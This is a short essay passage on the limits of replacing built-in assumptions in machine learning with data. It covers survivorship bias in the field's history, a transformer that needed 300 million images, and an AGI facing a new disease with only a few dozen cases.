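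The history is also a biased sample, because successful removals of built-in assumptions get more attention than failed ones. The transformer trained on 1.3 million images would have looked like a failure if nobody had tried it on 300 million. Successful removals also usually came with more data and faster computers, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Data can replace built-in assumptions only where someone can get enough of it. A Go program can play another million games overnight, but an AGI advising doctors in the first week of an unknown disease might have a few dozen cases, and no amount of computing power would supply millions more. It could draw on what it had learned about other diseases, but it would then be assuming that the new one resembles them.
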